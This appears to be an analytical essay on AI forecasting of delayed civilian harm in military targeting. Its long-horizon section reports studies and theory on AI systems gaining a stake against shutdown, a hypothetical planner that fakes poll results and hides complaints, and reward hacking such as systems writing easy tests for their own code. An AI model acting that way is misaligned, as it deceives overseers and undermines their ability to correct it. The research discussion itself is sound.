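*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports that a simpler penalty has since reduced harm by language models, but also reduced the useful help they gave. In the same study, the models seemed to choose safer ways of helping when they received automatic reports of errors that earlier actions had caused. Planners may likewise find a message that the pumps will stop on day 3 more useful than a lower overall score.

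### Asking a language model to list consequences

A language model can suggest consequences that nobody put into a simulator. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those. The model rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when every new event is unlikely. The model then describes how the most important events would affect particular groups of people, and the system uses these descriptions to revise the advice.

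The method improved results by over 20% on 100 prompts about indirect harm. It also led a model to warn against cheating in car emissions tests, in a case based on the Volkswagen scandal. The researchers removed the names and dates, but the model could still have learned about the scandal in training, so the warning is weak evidence of foresight.

Of the errors in the projected chains of events, 71.6% were in the causal links and only 5.4% concerned timing. The experiments used small models that are now old, so today's models may make fewer errors. The lack of numerical probabilities is a more lasting problem. The label "low likelihood, high severity" fits both a 1% chance of 5,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 500, which each average 50 deaths, but it could also fit an event with a much higher or lower average. Staff could use the list to check for missing consequences and take the numbers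 from elsewhere.

### Limits that block or escalate a recommendation

A hard limit stops a recommendation, or sends it to a person, however well it scores. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its limit on the risk that an action adds. It divides the odds of a specified harm with the action by the odds without it, then takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. Suppose an attack would raise the risk of a cholera outbreak from 2% to 10%. The odds would be 5.4 times as high, which gives a logarithm of 1.7. A limit of 1 would block the recommendation, but a limit of 2 would not.

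This measure is relative, so a limit of 1 would also block an action that raised a risk from 0.01% to 0.05%. A force would probably need a second limit on the number of deaths. Either limit works only if the forecast is sound. If the limit were 50 deaths, a full forecast for the invented city would predict 86 and trigger a review, but a 3-day forecast would predict 5 and the action would pass.

Blocking is not always safe. If the software shows nothing, hurried staff may consider only the 2 deaths expected from the blast. It would be better to withhold the recommendation but keep showing the forecast.

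### The danger of long horizons

A system that chooses actions and learns from their distant results may gain reasons to resist people. Raising its daily discount factor, γ, gives a death on day 60 more weight, but also makes staying in operation more valuable to the system. Suppose it earns 1 point for each day it runs. Its expected future is then worth 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.99. If avoiding a shutdown meant losing 30 points, the system would gain more than it lost only with the higher factor.

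*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for patient systems whose goals conflict with people's and contain nothing that discourages taking power. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that any arrangement that makes continued operation valuable to a system also makes shutdown a loss for that system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI city planner that invents poll results and hides complaints to get its preferred layout built.

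These are theoretical arguments and an imagined case. Experiments have produced a milder problem, reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained systems on tasks with flawed rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the systems learned to use early steps to make later rewards easier to get, for example by writing easy tests for their own code. In one simulated task, optimising over a longer horizon made such behaviour more likely. A targeting system rewarded for few recorded deaths by day 60 could similarly score well by favouring options after which nobody records deaths.

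Farquhar and colleagues propose short-horizon training, in which the system learns only from the reward for its current step, as if the discount factor were 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. This method prevented the multi-step tricks in all three test settings. But a trick reappeared when the overseer's score came from letting a fixed model finish the task and measuring the result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn against the kind of feedback that *RLHS* uses, which shows raters what happens later. That feedback may still help against advice that merely sounds good, a single-step problem that short-horizon training does not solve.

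Short-horizon training can also miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

### Separating the forecaster from the chooser

An AI system can forecast distant consequences without pursuing distant results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a forecaster called Scientist AI, which estimates probabilities but does not choose actions. In the 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues, the forecaster learns from a fixed set of data, and training never rewards a forecast for what happens after its release. Separate code that people can inspect selects what to release and applies the limits.

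The training data also distinguish facts from claims. If a utility says that repairs will take 10 days, the data record that the utility said so, and the forecaster estimates separately whether the claim is true. For delayed harm, the separation also lets the forecaster list the expected deaths for each day at full weight, so it needs no discount factor.

However, a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose the staff read a forecast of 86 deaths and arrange a temporary water supply, and only 5 people die. If engineers then train the forecaster to avoid such "errors", they may teach it to underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by making forecasts conditional, so the forecaster would predict 86 deaths without the supply and 5 with it. Later observations are used only as data for a future training run. Some forecasts also fulfil themselves, as when a predicted fuel shortage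 makes people hoard fuel. Several different forecasts could then come true, and the separate code has to select one by stated rules. That puts a choice back into the system, though people can inspect it.

Somebody could also turn the parts back into a long-range planner by writing a program that runs the forecaster on 10,000 options and carries out the best one. That program would choose actions based on their distant results, even though the forecaster alone does not. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have shown that such programs are safe. A military force could reduce this risk by having people propose the options and choose among them.

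The mathematical case for the forecaster itself also depends on assumptions. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous forecaster is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous forecasters at any level of training error and C is how much training could increase that share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both quantities are small but do not measure them. They also specify what the data preparation must achieve but do not provide a finished method. The 2025 paper already accepted that the forecaster might come to pursue goals despite its design.

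The proof does not cover errors caused by missing data, which are probably the greater danger in a war. A forecaster with no stake in the outcome will still predict too few deaths if its records end after a week. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding such a forecaster with other, partly independent controls.

The separation is worth adopting for targeting even if the proof turns out to be weak. It has few drawbacks, because a human has to make the decision anyway and needs the forecast more than a ranking.

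### A design for the invented city

A system for the city could combine a forecaster, a fixed set of review rules, and people who propose options and choose among them. Its inputs would include a map of what the substation supplies, backup fuel stocks, the number of people served, repair estimates, disease reports and hospital conditions. Each input would have a source and a date. The software would treat a missing value as unknown, never as zero.

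For each option, a chain of causal models would estimate deaths day by day, without discounting later deaths, until the total stopped rising. A language model would search for consequences the causal models leave out, and an engineer would check its suggestions.

The forecast would also show how much the estimated death toll depends on uncertain inputs. If one engineer puts the chance of a 60-day repair at 30% and another at 60%, the average of 86 deaths becomes a range from 71 to 116.

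The next table shows when the software would ask for a human review. The limits are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Trigger | In the city | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A repair estimate is more than 14 days old | It is 3 months old | An engineer updates it |
| The chance of more than 30 days without treated water is above 10% | 40% | A public health adviser reviews the forecast |
| Doubling the window adds more than 10% to the deaths | Going from 60 to 120 days adds none | No review |
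| The models leave out a service that depends on the substation | The language model finds that the sewage pumps are missing | An engineer adds them or records the gap |
| Any plausible case exceeds 500 deaths | 698 if the hospitals fail | A higher commander reviews the attack |

Until the reviews are complete, the software would show the forecast and the open questions but not rank the options. A reviewer could correct an input only by recording a reason, and the original value would stay visible.

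The limits also determine how many specialists the force needs. If 60 assessments a week each require 4 hours of review, that is 240 hours of work, or six full-time reviewers. A force with only two would be tempted to raise the limits until two could handle the work. Someone outside the targeting staff should therefore have to approve any change to the limits.

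## Testing whether AI systems notice delayed harm

The invented city is still only a design. Armed forces already use other AI systems to choose targets, and they keep most of the details secret. The public knows more about how quickly these systems find targets than about what they predict will happen to civilians afterwards.

### What today's targeting systems produce

Palantir, an American data company, builds the Maven Smart System, the main AI-supported targeting platform of the US armed forces. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar and written reports to detect and track possible targets. It has components for command and control, target intelligence and damage assessment (Defense One, 2026). According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer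 from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that forces use such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Palantir also offers a tool called the Collateral Concern Check. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, a Palantir engineer explains that the tool searches for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian sites within a chosen distance of a target. Staff choose the distance and the data, but the tool always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide list of protected sites.

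Suppose the waterworks in the invented city is 6 kilometres from the substation. A search within 1 kilometre would miss it. A search within 10 kilometres would find it, along with every listed school and clinic in that circle, but would not show that the waterworks depends on the substation for power. Adding more data would not solve this, because the tool searches by distance and the harm spreads through the power supply.

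The published accuracy figures for Maven also concern finding objects. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Maven has probably improved since then, but detecting tanks more accurately would still not enable it to predict delayed harm such as a cholera outbreak.

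Less official information is available about Israel's systems. Journalists describe Gospel as software that recommends buildings to attack and Lavender as software that marks people as suspected fighters. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision and follow the law of armed conflict. According to a Washington Post investigation cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the military used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes in Gaza after it ran out of targets chosen before the war.

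The table separates the main findings by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A government version of the chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Official document: a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer |
| A Palantir tool searches for civilian sites around a target | Company statement at a demonstration |
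| Israel used AI tools to generate targets in Gaza | Press accounts |
| These systems do not forecast lost services, disease or hunger | Inference: none of the accounts above describes such a forecast |

The inference is reasonable but could be wrong, since a classified component might make such forecasts. The nearest hint of this comes from Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit group, who told the magazine that AI could model more accurately how weapons would damage critical civilian infrastructure. That is a possible future use, and it would cover only the damage, not the illness or loss of water that could follow.

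The gap could matter most in a large war. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China, including infrastructure. He values tools that check for civilians but considers them "not applicable" to such a war. If planners took that view, they would stop using the checks just as they began the attacks most likely to cause delayed harm.

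### The strikes in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that an early version of Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. In this study, Airwars, a non-profit group that records civilian harm, looked for evidence that military AI makes attacks more precise and so protects civilians, as its supporters often argue.

The analysis compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

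| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19. The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. About 9 of the first 64 strikes harmed civilians, compared with a little over 30 of the next 153, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

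It is even harder to say what part AI played. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths, and so could Maven, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

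A country with similar rule changes but without Maven would make a useful comparison. Iraq and Syria would not work, because Maven arrived there in the same month. Researchers could also compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which are which. In one exception, a US military spokesperson told Airwars there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting for a February 2024 strike, but outsiders cannot check that answer.

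The Somali figures therefore don't show that AI increased civilian harm, and they don't support the claim that AI reduced it. They also cover only immediate harm. The United States was mainly attacking insurgents, so even a complete count of later deaths in Somalia would be a poor guide to the delayed harm from attacks on a power grid.

### Language models in simulated wars

Maven has included at least two chatbots, Grok and Anthropic's Claude, so it matters how language models behave when they choose targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports the most relevant published test, which used GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1.

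In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an invented air war for 14 turns, each representing one day. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included peace talks, sanctions, and strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with 10 set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

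Two of the four measures count strikes on civilian and on dual-use targets. The other two use a casualty value for each target type. One measures the average strike on a civilian or dual-use target, and the other measures the worst strike in each simulation.

| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
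| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.5 | 67% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | About a third | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.9 | 17% | 14.8 |

The six countries together could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 used only about 1.4% of them to attack civilian targets. Still, every model chose such attacks in some simulations. The models also became more dangerous as the war went on, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

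The setup may have encouraged violence, since half the listed actions were strikes, and Drinkall did not have human officers play for comparison. All three models are also old by late 2026 standards. The results are better evidence that models differ from one another than they are evidence of how a current model would advise a commander.

None of the four measures includes indirect harm. To set the casualty values, Drinkall searched a database of violent events from 2015 to 2024, took the three deadliest events for each type of target, and averaged the civilian deaths. For power facilities, these events killed 18, 8 and 5 people, which gives a value of 10. A railway station has a value of 30. A model could therefore improve its average score by attacking power stations instead of railway stations, even if the power cuts later killed far more people.

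Every power facility has the same value, 10, whether or not a hospital depends on it. In the invented city, that is more than the 2 deaths expected from the blast but far below the 86 expected in total. The simulation ends after two weeks, so a 60-day repair would look much like a 20-day one. Drinkall presents the values as a way to compare models, not as forecasts of deaths, and the values should not be used to judge whether a model notices delayed harm.

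The same paper also reviews tests with different aims. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues measured how readily models escalate a crisis. In 2025, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful orders and recorded whether they refused. Refusal is a sensible measure for an order to bomb a hospital. But whether an attack on a substation is lawful may depend on how many people it will leave without water, so a model first has to estimate that number.

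Specialised models, such as Machefer and colleagues' hunger models, provide better evidence than these war games about forecasting months ahead, but they do not estimate how much harm one attack would add.

### A test that would answer the question

One US Senate bill would require testing military AI with a realistic civilian presence, and another would require error rates no higher than those of trained people. Just Security finds that the bills give little detail about what a successful test should show. A system could do well at spotting civilians near a target and still miss the 300,000 people who would lose their water.

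A test for delayed harm could work like this:

1. Researchers collect past attacks on infrastructure for which somebody recorded the later effects. They include attacks that a utility repaired quickly, so that a system cannot score well by always predicting disaster.
2. For each attack, they assemble only the information that was available on the day of the decision.
3. The system forecasts the loss of services, illness and deaths after, say, 7, 30 and 90 days. It also recommends one of several options.
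4. Trained military staff and a simple rule, such as the average of past repair times, make forecasts for the same cases.
5. Researchers score the forecasts and the recommendations separately.

The scoring rule should be "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. A common example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

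Squaring the difference matters because it gives honest forecasts the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of a long outage. If researchers scored the plain difference, where lower is better, an honest forecast of 40% would have an expected score of 0.48, while a forecast of 0% would do better, at 0.40. With the Brier score, the honest forecast does better, at 0.24 against 0.40. Scoring the plain difference could therefore teach a system to ignore the long outage.

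Suppose researchers test three systems on ten invented attacks like the one on the city. In all ten, the pumps stop on day 3. Repairs take 10 days in six cases and 60 days in the other four. The systems forecast whether the pumps will be out of service on day 7 and on day 30.

| System | Forecast for day 7 | Brier score | Forecast for day 30 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects every repair to be quick | 98% in all cases | 0.0004 | 5% in all cases | 0.36 |
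| Knows only the average | 98% in all cases | 0.0004 | 40% in all cases | 0.24 |
| Can tell the cases apart | 98% in all cases | 0.0004 | 80% in the four long cases, 10% in the others | 0.02 |

A test that stopped on day 7 would give all three systems the same excellent score. On day 30, the system that predicts quick repairs scores worse than the one that always predicts the average. Only the system that can distinguish between the cases would help a commander choose between two substations.

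Predicting the number of deaths requires a different score from predicting whether harm will occur. Researchers could ask for a range that has an 80% chance of containing the true number. A standard proper score for such a range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true number falls outside it, so lower is better. In the invented city, the total is 26 deaths with a short outage and 176 with a long one. A range of 20 to 40 scores 20 in the short case and 1,380 in the long one, for an average of 564 over the ten attacks. A range of 20 to 200 scores 180 every time, so the wider range does better.

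### Pairs of cases

Good forecasts don't guarantee good recommendations. To test the recommendations, researchers could write pairs of cases that are identical except for the late harm. For example, the waterworks could have 2 days of backup fuel in one case and 60 days in the other, with the same blast and military advantage in both.

The forecast should clearly differ between the two versions, but the recommendation may not need to, because a large enough advantage might justify the attack in both. Researchers can avoid this question by offering two options with the same advantage, such as attacking now or attacking after a temporary water supply is in place. The system should recommend waiting for the temporary supply if the waterworks has only 2 days of fuel, though the supply would make little difference with 60 days of fuel.

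The test also needs control pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the waterworks. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some recommendations will change even when no relevant fact has changed. Running every case several times would show how often that happens.

### How the test could mislead

A language model's training data may include the outcomes of the test cases. A model trained on accounts of Iraq in 1991, for example, can "predict" disease after the loss of electricity without reasoning about the cause. Removing names and dates helps only a little, because the model may still identify the event from the remaining details. Researchers can ask it to guess the real event and discard the cases it identifies, but it might reproduce an outcome from its training data without naming the event.

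Attacks that took place after the model's training data ended are safer test cases, but they leave less time to observe the results. Six months after that date, for example, evaluators cannot yet score a one-year forecast. The cleanest method is to record forecasts about current outages and score them later, but the armed forces may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

People who write the cases can also give away the answer. Someone who knows that cholera broke out in Basrah in 2015 is likely to mention the sewage in the streets, and may leave the same detail out of a case where nobody fell ill. Using complete documents from the time, or writers who do not know the outcome, would reduce this problem. If the system can search the internet, researchers also need to block web pages published after the events.

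Few attacks have good records of what followed, so a test may be too small to separate skill from luck. If a system chooses the less harmful of two options in 14 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 48% to 85%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Ten attacks on the same power grid in one winter would add less information than ten attacks in different wars, because repairs would depend on the same spare parts and crews. Peacetime power cuts could supply hundreds more cases for testing forecasts of repair times, but repairs usually take longer in a war.

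Disputed death tolls can change which system scores better. Suppose one system predicts 45,000 additional child deaths in Iraq in 1991 and another predicts 5,000. The higher forecast would score better against the survey from that year, and the lower one would score better against the later surveys. Researchers should score both forecasts against each credible estimate and report whether the ranking changes. They can be more confident when scoring forecasts of lost services, because a utility's log may show exactly when the pumps stopped and restarted.

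The easiest mistake is to give a model credit just for mentioning late harm. A marker with a checklist might award points whenever an answer includes the word "cholera", even if the recommendation would have been the same without it. Suppose a model warns of disease in 95 of 100 cases with 2 days of backup fuel, and in 90 of the matching cases with 60 days. Its warnings then barely depend on how much fuel is left. Suppose also that its recommendation changes in 30 of those 100 pairs, and in 25 of 100 control pairs where only a name differs. The late harm then explains only about 5 of the 30 changes.

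## Using the forecast in the decision and checking it afterwards

Even a system that passed such a test would protect civilians only if commanders used its forecasts well. A forecast also changes what a commander can later claim not to have known.

### How software changes what a commander can foresee

Geairon's argument that AI changes which harm is foreseeable in practice, but not the law, has six steps:

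1. An attack is lawful or unlawful depending on the harm that a commander could reasonably anticipate when deciding.
2. Without software, staff can usually describe indirect harm only in general terms.
3. Software can estimate how long an outage will last, which areas will lose power, and what will happen to water and hospitals.
4. A commander who has those estimates can less easily call the harm unforeseeable, so others can expect more care.
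5. The software also influences which harms staff notice, so harm that the data represent badly may drop out of the assessment.
6. Reviewers can judge the decision only if they can trace how people interpreted and weighed the output.

Lawyers widely accept the starting point. The claim that staff without software can describe indirect harm only vaguely is less certain. In the invented city, an engineer with a map of the grid could probably find out within hours that the waterworks has 2 days of backup fuel. Software would help more where a staff has hundreds of targets and few engineers. Commanders answer for what they could have learned as well as what they knew, so software that makes the information easier to get could raise the standard even for a commander who never uses it.

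The claim that software can estimate how long an outage will last is the weakest part of the argument, because armed forces have published so little about their tools. Even a precise-looking forecast gives a commander no extra foresight if it is no better than a guess.

Geairon gives a strike near a school as an example of harm that may go uncounted. It can disrupt lessons for months, and the neighbourhood may lose a shelter and a meeting place. Software that reports only deaths and hours without power would show none of this. Geairon concludes that protecting infrastructure depends less on AI's technical performance than on careful, well-documented legal reasoning. This conclusion understates the importance of accuracy. If a forecast for the city stopped after 3 days, reviewers could later see from good records what had gone wrong, but those records would not have helped the commander foresee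 most of the 84 deaths from lost water.

### Whether a commander must use the software

Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and states usually understand "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander who has weeks to plan an attack on a substation and a well-tested forecasting tool would find it hard to justify not using the tool, while one who has only ten minutes or an untested tool would have a good reason not to.

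The case for requiring software that recognises protective emblems, such as the red cross, would be simpler than the case for requiring repair forecasts. A person can check the software's output by looking at the image, but nobody can check on the day of the attack whether a repair will take 60 days.

The legal test is what a reasonable commander could have expected, so a commander who uses the software cannot treat its output as the limit of what was foreseeable. One who declines to use it still has to look for the same information elsewhere. The table applies this to the invented city.

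| Situation | Is the later harm foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| The staff have reliable software and enough time, but do not run it | Yes, if the software would have predicted the harm |
| The staff distrust the software and consult an engineer, who expects a long repair | Yes, because of the engineer's estimate |
| The software leaves out the sewage pumps, but the staff have a map that shows them | Yes, because a reasonable commander would have had someone check the map |
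| The software misses a shortage of parts that only the utility knows about | Probably not |
| A unit without the software has minutes to decide | Only as far as the unit already knows what the substation supplies |

The International Criminal Court's crime is narrower than the proportionality rule because it requires the commander to know that the attack will cause the harm. A commander who sincerely believed a forecast that left out the sewage pumps might therefore break the rule without committing the crime. The knowledge requirement also gives commanders a reason to avoid forecasts, since a forecast of 86 deaths is evidence of what they knew. An armed force can weaken that incentive by requiring a written reason whenever its staff attack shared infrastructure without a forecast.

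### The case against numbers and speed

Taylor Woodcock warns that armed forces use decision-support systems to reduce friction in human judgement, which encourages people to accept the results uncritically. Another concern is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A commander who first reads an estimate of 26 deaths may settle on 40 after learning that the repair could take a long time, although the average is 86.

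US forces once used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher level. A staff that expects 29 deaths under a cut-off of 30 may feel that it has permission and stop looking for ways to reduce the number, even though the cut-off did not define how many deaths were lawful. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018. Any system that triggers a review at a fixed number of deaths carries the same risk, so staff should have to look for precautions even when the forecast is below that number.

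Most of the measured evidence on how relying on AI affects experts comes from outside the military. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in about 22% of those they later did without it. AI use was not randomized, so something else may explain part of the drop, and the figures concern lost skill, not excessive trust. Press accounts of Israel's Lavender system, cited by Just Security, describe excessive trust more directly. Operators reportedly often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions. We cannot tell from these accounts how many mistakes the same operators would have made without it.

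At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, or 425 a day. If each target needed 4 hours of review, the work would require more than 200 people on 8-hour shifts. If only one target in 20 involved infrastructure that civilians depend on, 11 people could review those. Sorting the targets first would therefore make specialist review far more practical, if the sorting is reliable.

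### Judgement without software

There is good reason to think people also neglect delayed harm when they work without software, which would weaken the critics' case. The standard collateral damage estimate focuses on the area around the target, and the ICRC and Morais Figueiredo warn that assessments overlook reverberating harm.

People also misjudge immediate harm. Just Security recounts that an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. One of the ten was an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car. Before the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Neither case concerned delayed harm, and the role of AI in the Minab strike is unclear. Still, they are a reason to compare a forecasting system with how staffs actually work rather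 than with ideal human judgement.

The critics' objections are strongest against how a force presents and rushes its forecasts, and it can change both without giving up forecasting. Staff could write down their own estimate before they see the software's. If they expect a 10-day repair and the software gives a 40% chance of 60 days, the disagreement is a reason to call an engineer. Trainers could plant errors in practice forecasts and count how many the staff notice. If a team caught 14 of 20 errors with an hour for each forecast but only 5 of 20 with ten minutes, the force would have evidence for limiting the pace.

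### Forecasts as threats or excuses

The same forecast of civilian suffering could be used to prevent harm or to cause it. A government might use it to make threats more frightening, or to pressure a population until its leaders give in. On the usual view, such pressure is not a military advantage, and attacks meant mainly to terrorise civilians are illegal.

An armed force can reduce this risk by restricting who may run forecasts and by presenting each forecast with ways to reduce the harm. An outside inspector can compare the options that commanders chose with those they rejected. If commanders repeatedly chose the more harmful of two options with the same military advantage, the inspector should ask why. These measures may restrain individual officers, but they would do little against a government whose policy is to make civilians suffer.

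People can also use a forecast to make a decision look lawful after they have made it. In the invented city, targeting staff who wanted approval could shorten the assessment window to 3 days and report 5 deaths instead of 86. They could also rerun the model with different repair times until the total fell below the review limit. Each run might look reasonable on its own. The software should keep every run, including those the staff discard, and someone outside the targeting staff should set the window before anybody sees a result.

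### From planning to follow-up

Good procedure starts before anyone has decided on an attack. Engineers trace what the substation supplies, and health specialists find out which diseases are present and how well the hospitals are coping. The staff then compare options that offer a similar military advantage, including delaying the attack or providing a temporary water supply.

For each option, the staff record their assumptions, with a source and date for each. The record should also include the software version, every forecast, any changes people made to the inputs, and the commander's reasons for the final choice. Without these details, a reviewer could not tell whether a low estimate came from bad data, a software fault, or a person who overruled the data and the software.

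Forecasting continues after the attack. Suppose the attack on the city goes ahead without a temporary supply. On day 5, the utility reports that it lacks a part. This is three times as likely in a 60-day repair as in a 10-day one. The table shows how the report changes the forecast if we still assume 3 deaths for each day without treated water and 2 from the blast.

| Day | New information | Chance of a 60-day repair | Expected total deaths |
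|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | 40% | 86 |
| 5 | The utility lacks a part | 67% | 126 |
| 11 | The power is still off | 100% | 176 |

These updates can save lives, because on day 11 most of the expected deaths have not happened yet. If the attacker then agrees to a local ceasefire, a convoy brings in fuel, and the pumps restart at the beginning of day 15, the city will have gone 12 days without treated water, and the total will be 38 deaths instead of 176. The staff also need to revise their estimates for nearby targets, because the utility has used up fuel and parts that it would need after another attack.

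Somebody has to be responsible for finding out what happened after the strike. Investigations of civilian harm tend to start with a report that a strike killed people at a particular place. The death of a child from diarrhoea three weeks after the pumps stop will rarely lead to such a report. An assigned team could check the utility's pumping log, clinic records and death registers after, say, 7, 30 and 90 days. Where it has no access, it could ask aid agencies, or at least record that the outcome is unknown.

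The last step is to correct the software and the staff's habits. A single surprise does not prove a forecast wrong. If the software gave a 40% chance of a long repair in each of 20 attacks, about 8 long repairs would be normal. If there were 14, its forecasts would very probably be too optimistic, because 14 or more would occur less than 1% of the time if the 40% figure were correct. This calculation assumes that the length of one repair does not depend on another. If all 20 repairs depended on the same factory for parts, the force would have weaker evidence that the software was wrong, but a strong reason to include the factory in its forecasts.

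### The American programme

The United States began building a programme to do some of this work in 2022 but has since cut most of the programme. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the Pentagon was to finish by the end of September 2025. The plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians are and a deeper analysis of risks before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Congress also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands and trains their staff.

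The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), reported on 13 May that the department had made progress until early 2025 but had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing or shrinking the Center. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision by April 2026. Meanwhile, offices stopped work, reassigned staff and let funding end. The inspectors concluded that the department may be breaking its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

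The programme had problems before the cuts. Fourteen offices told the inspectors that they struggled to hire and train qualified people, and the steering committee did not establish who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Only 3 of 10 combatant commands showed evidence that their plans even partly addressed the civilian environment. The inspectors also give inconsistent counts of the objectives that were mostly complete in February 2025, with 7 in the main text and 6 in an appendix that reviews each objective.

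The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that the department complies with the law because the Center still has full-time staff. He rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. He expected a review of the Center to finish in January 2026 and a review of the wider policy by the end of the year. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme and that criticism may lead to its partial restoration.

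### How many people are left

Press reports give very different staff figures, mainly because they count different groups. The figures for the Center come from its annual report for 2025, which the Pentagon had not released when The Intercept received it for *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026) gives a much larger figure.

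| Group | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |
| Civilian harm team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East | 10 | 1 | The Intercept |
| Probably the whole programme | Nearly 200 | About two dozen | Direct Message News |

The figures are compatible if the "unit" of nearly 200 people includes staff at the commands, the armed services and the Pentagon as well as the Center, which itself had 40 people in January 2025. Two defence officials confirmed in July 2026 that the Center still had 9, but the total for the whole programme is less certain.

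Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon ended the programme in 2025 or only reduced it. The Center still exists and the policy remains in force on paper, but a staff of 9 could not do much of the work in the original plan. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's civilian harm assessments before losing his job, told The Intercept that the Pentagon kept it going mainly to be able to say it was following the law. Bryant is a critic with a personal stake, but a current official agreed with him.

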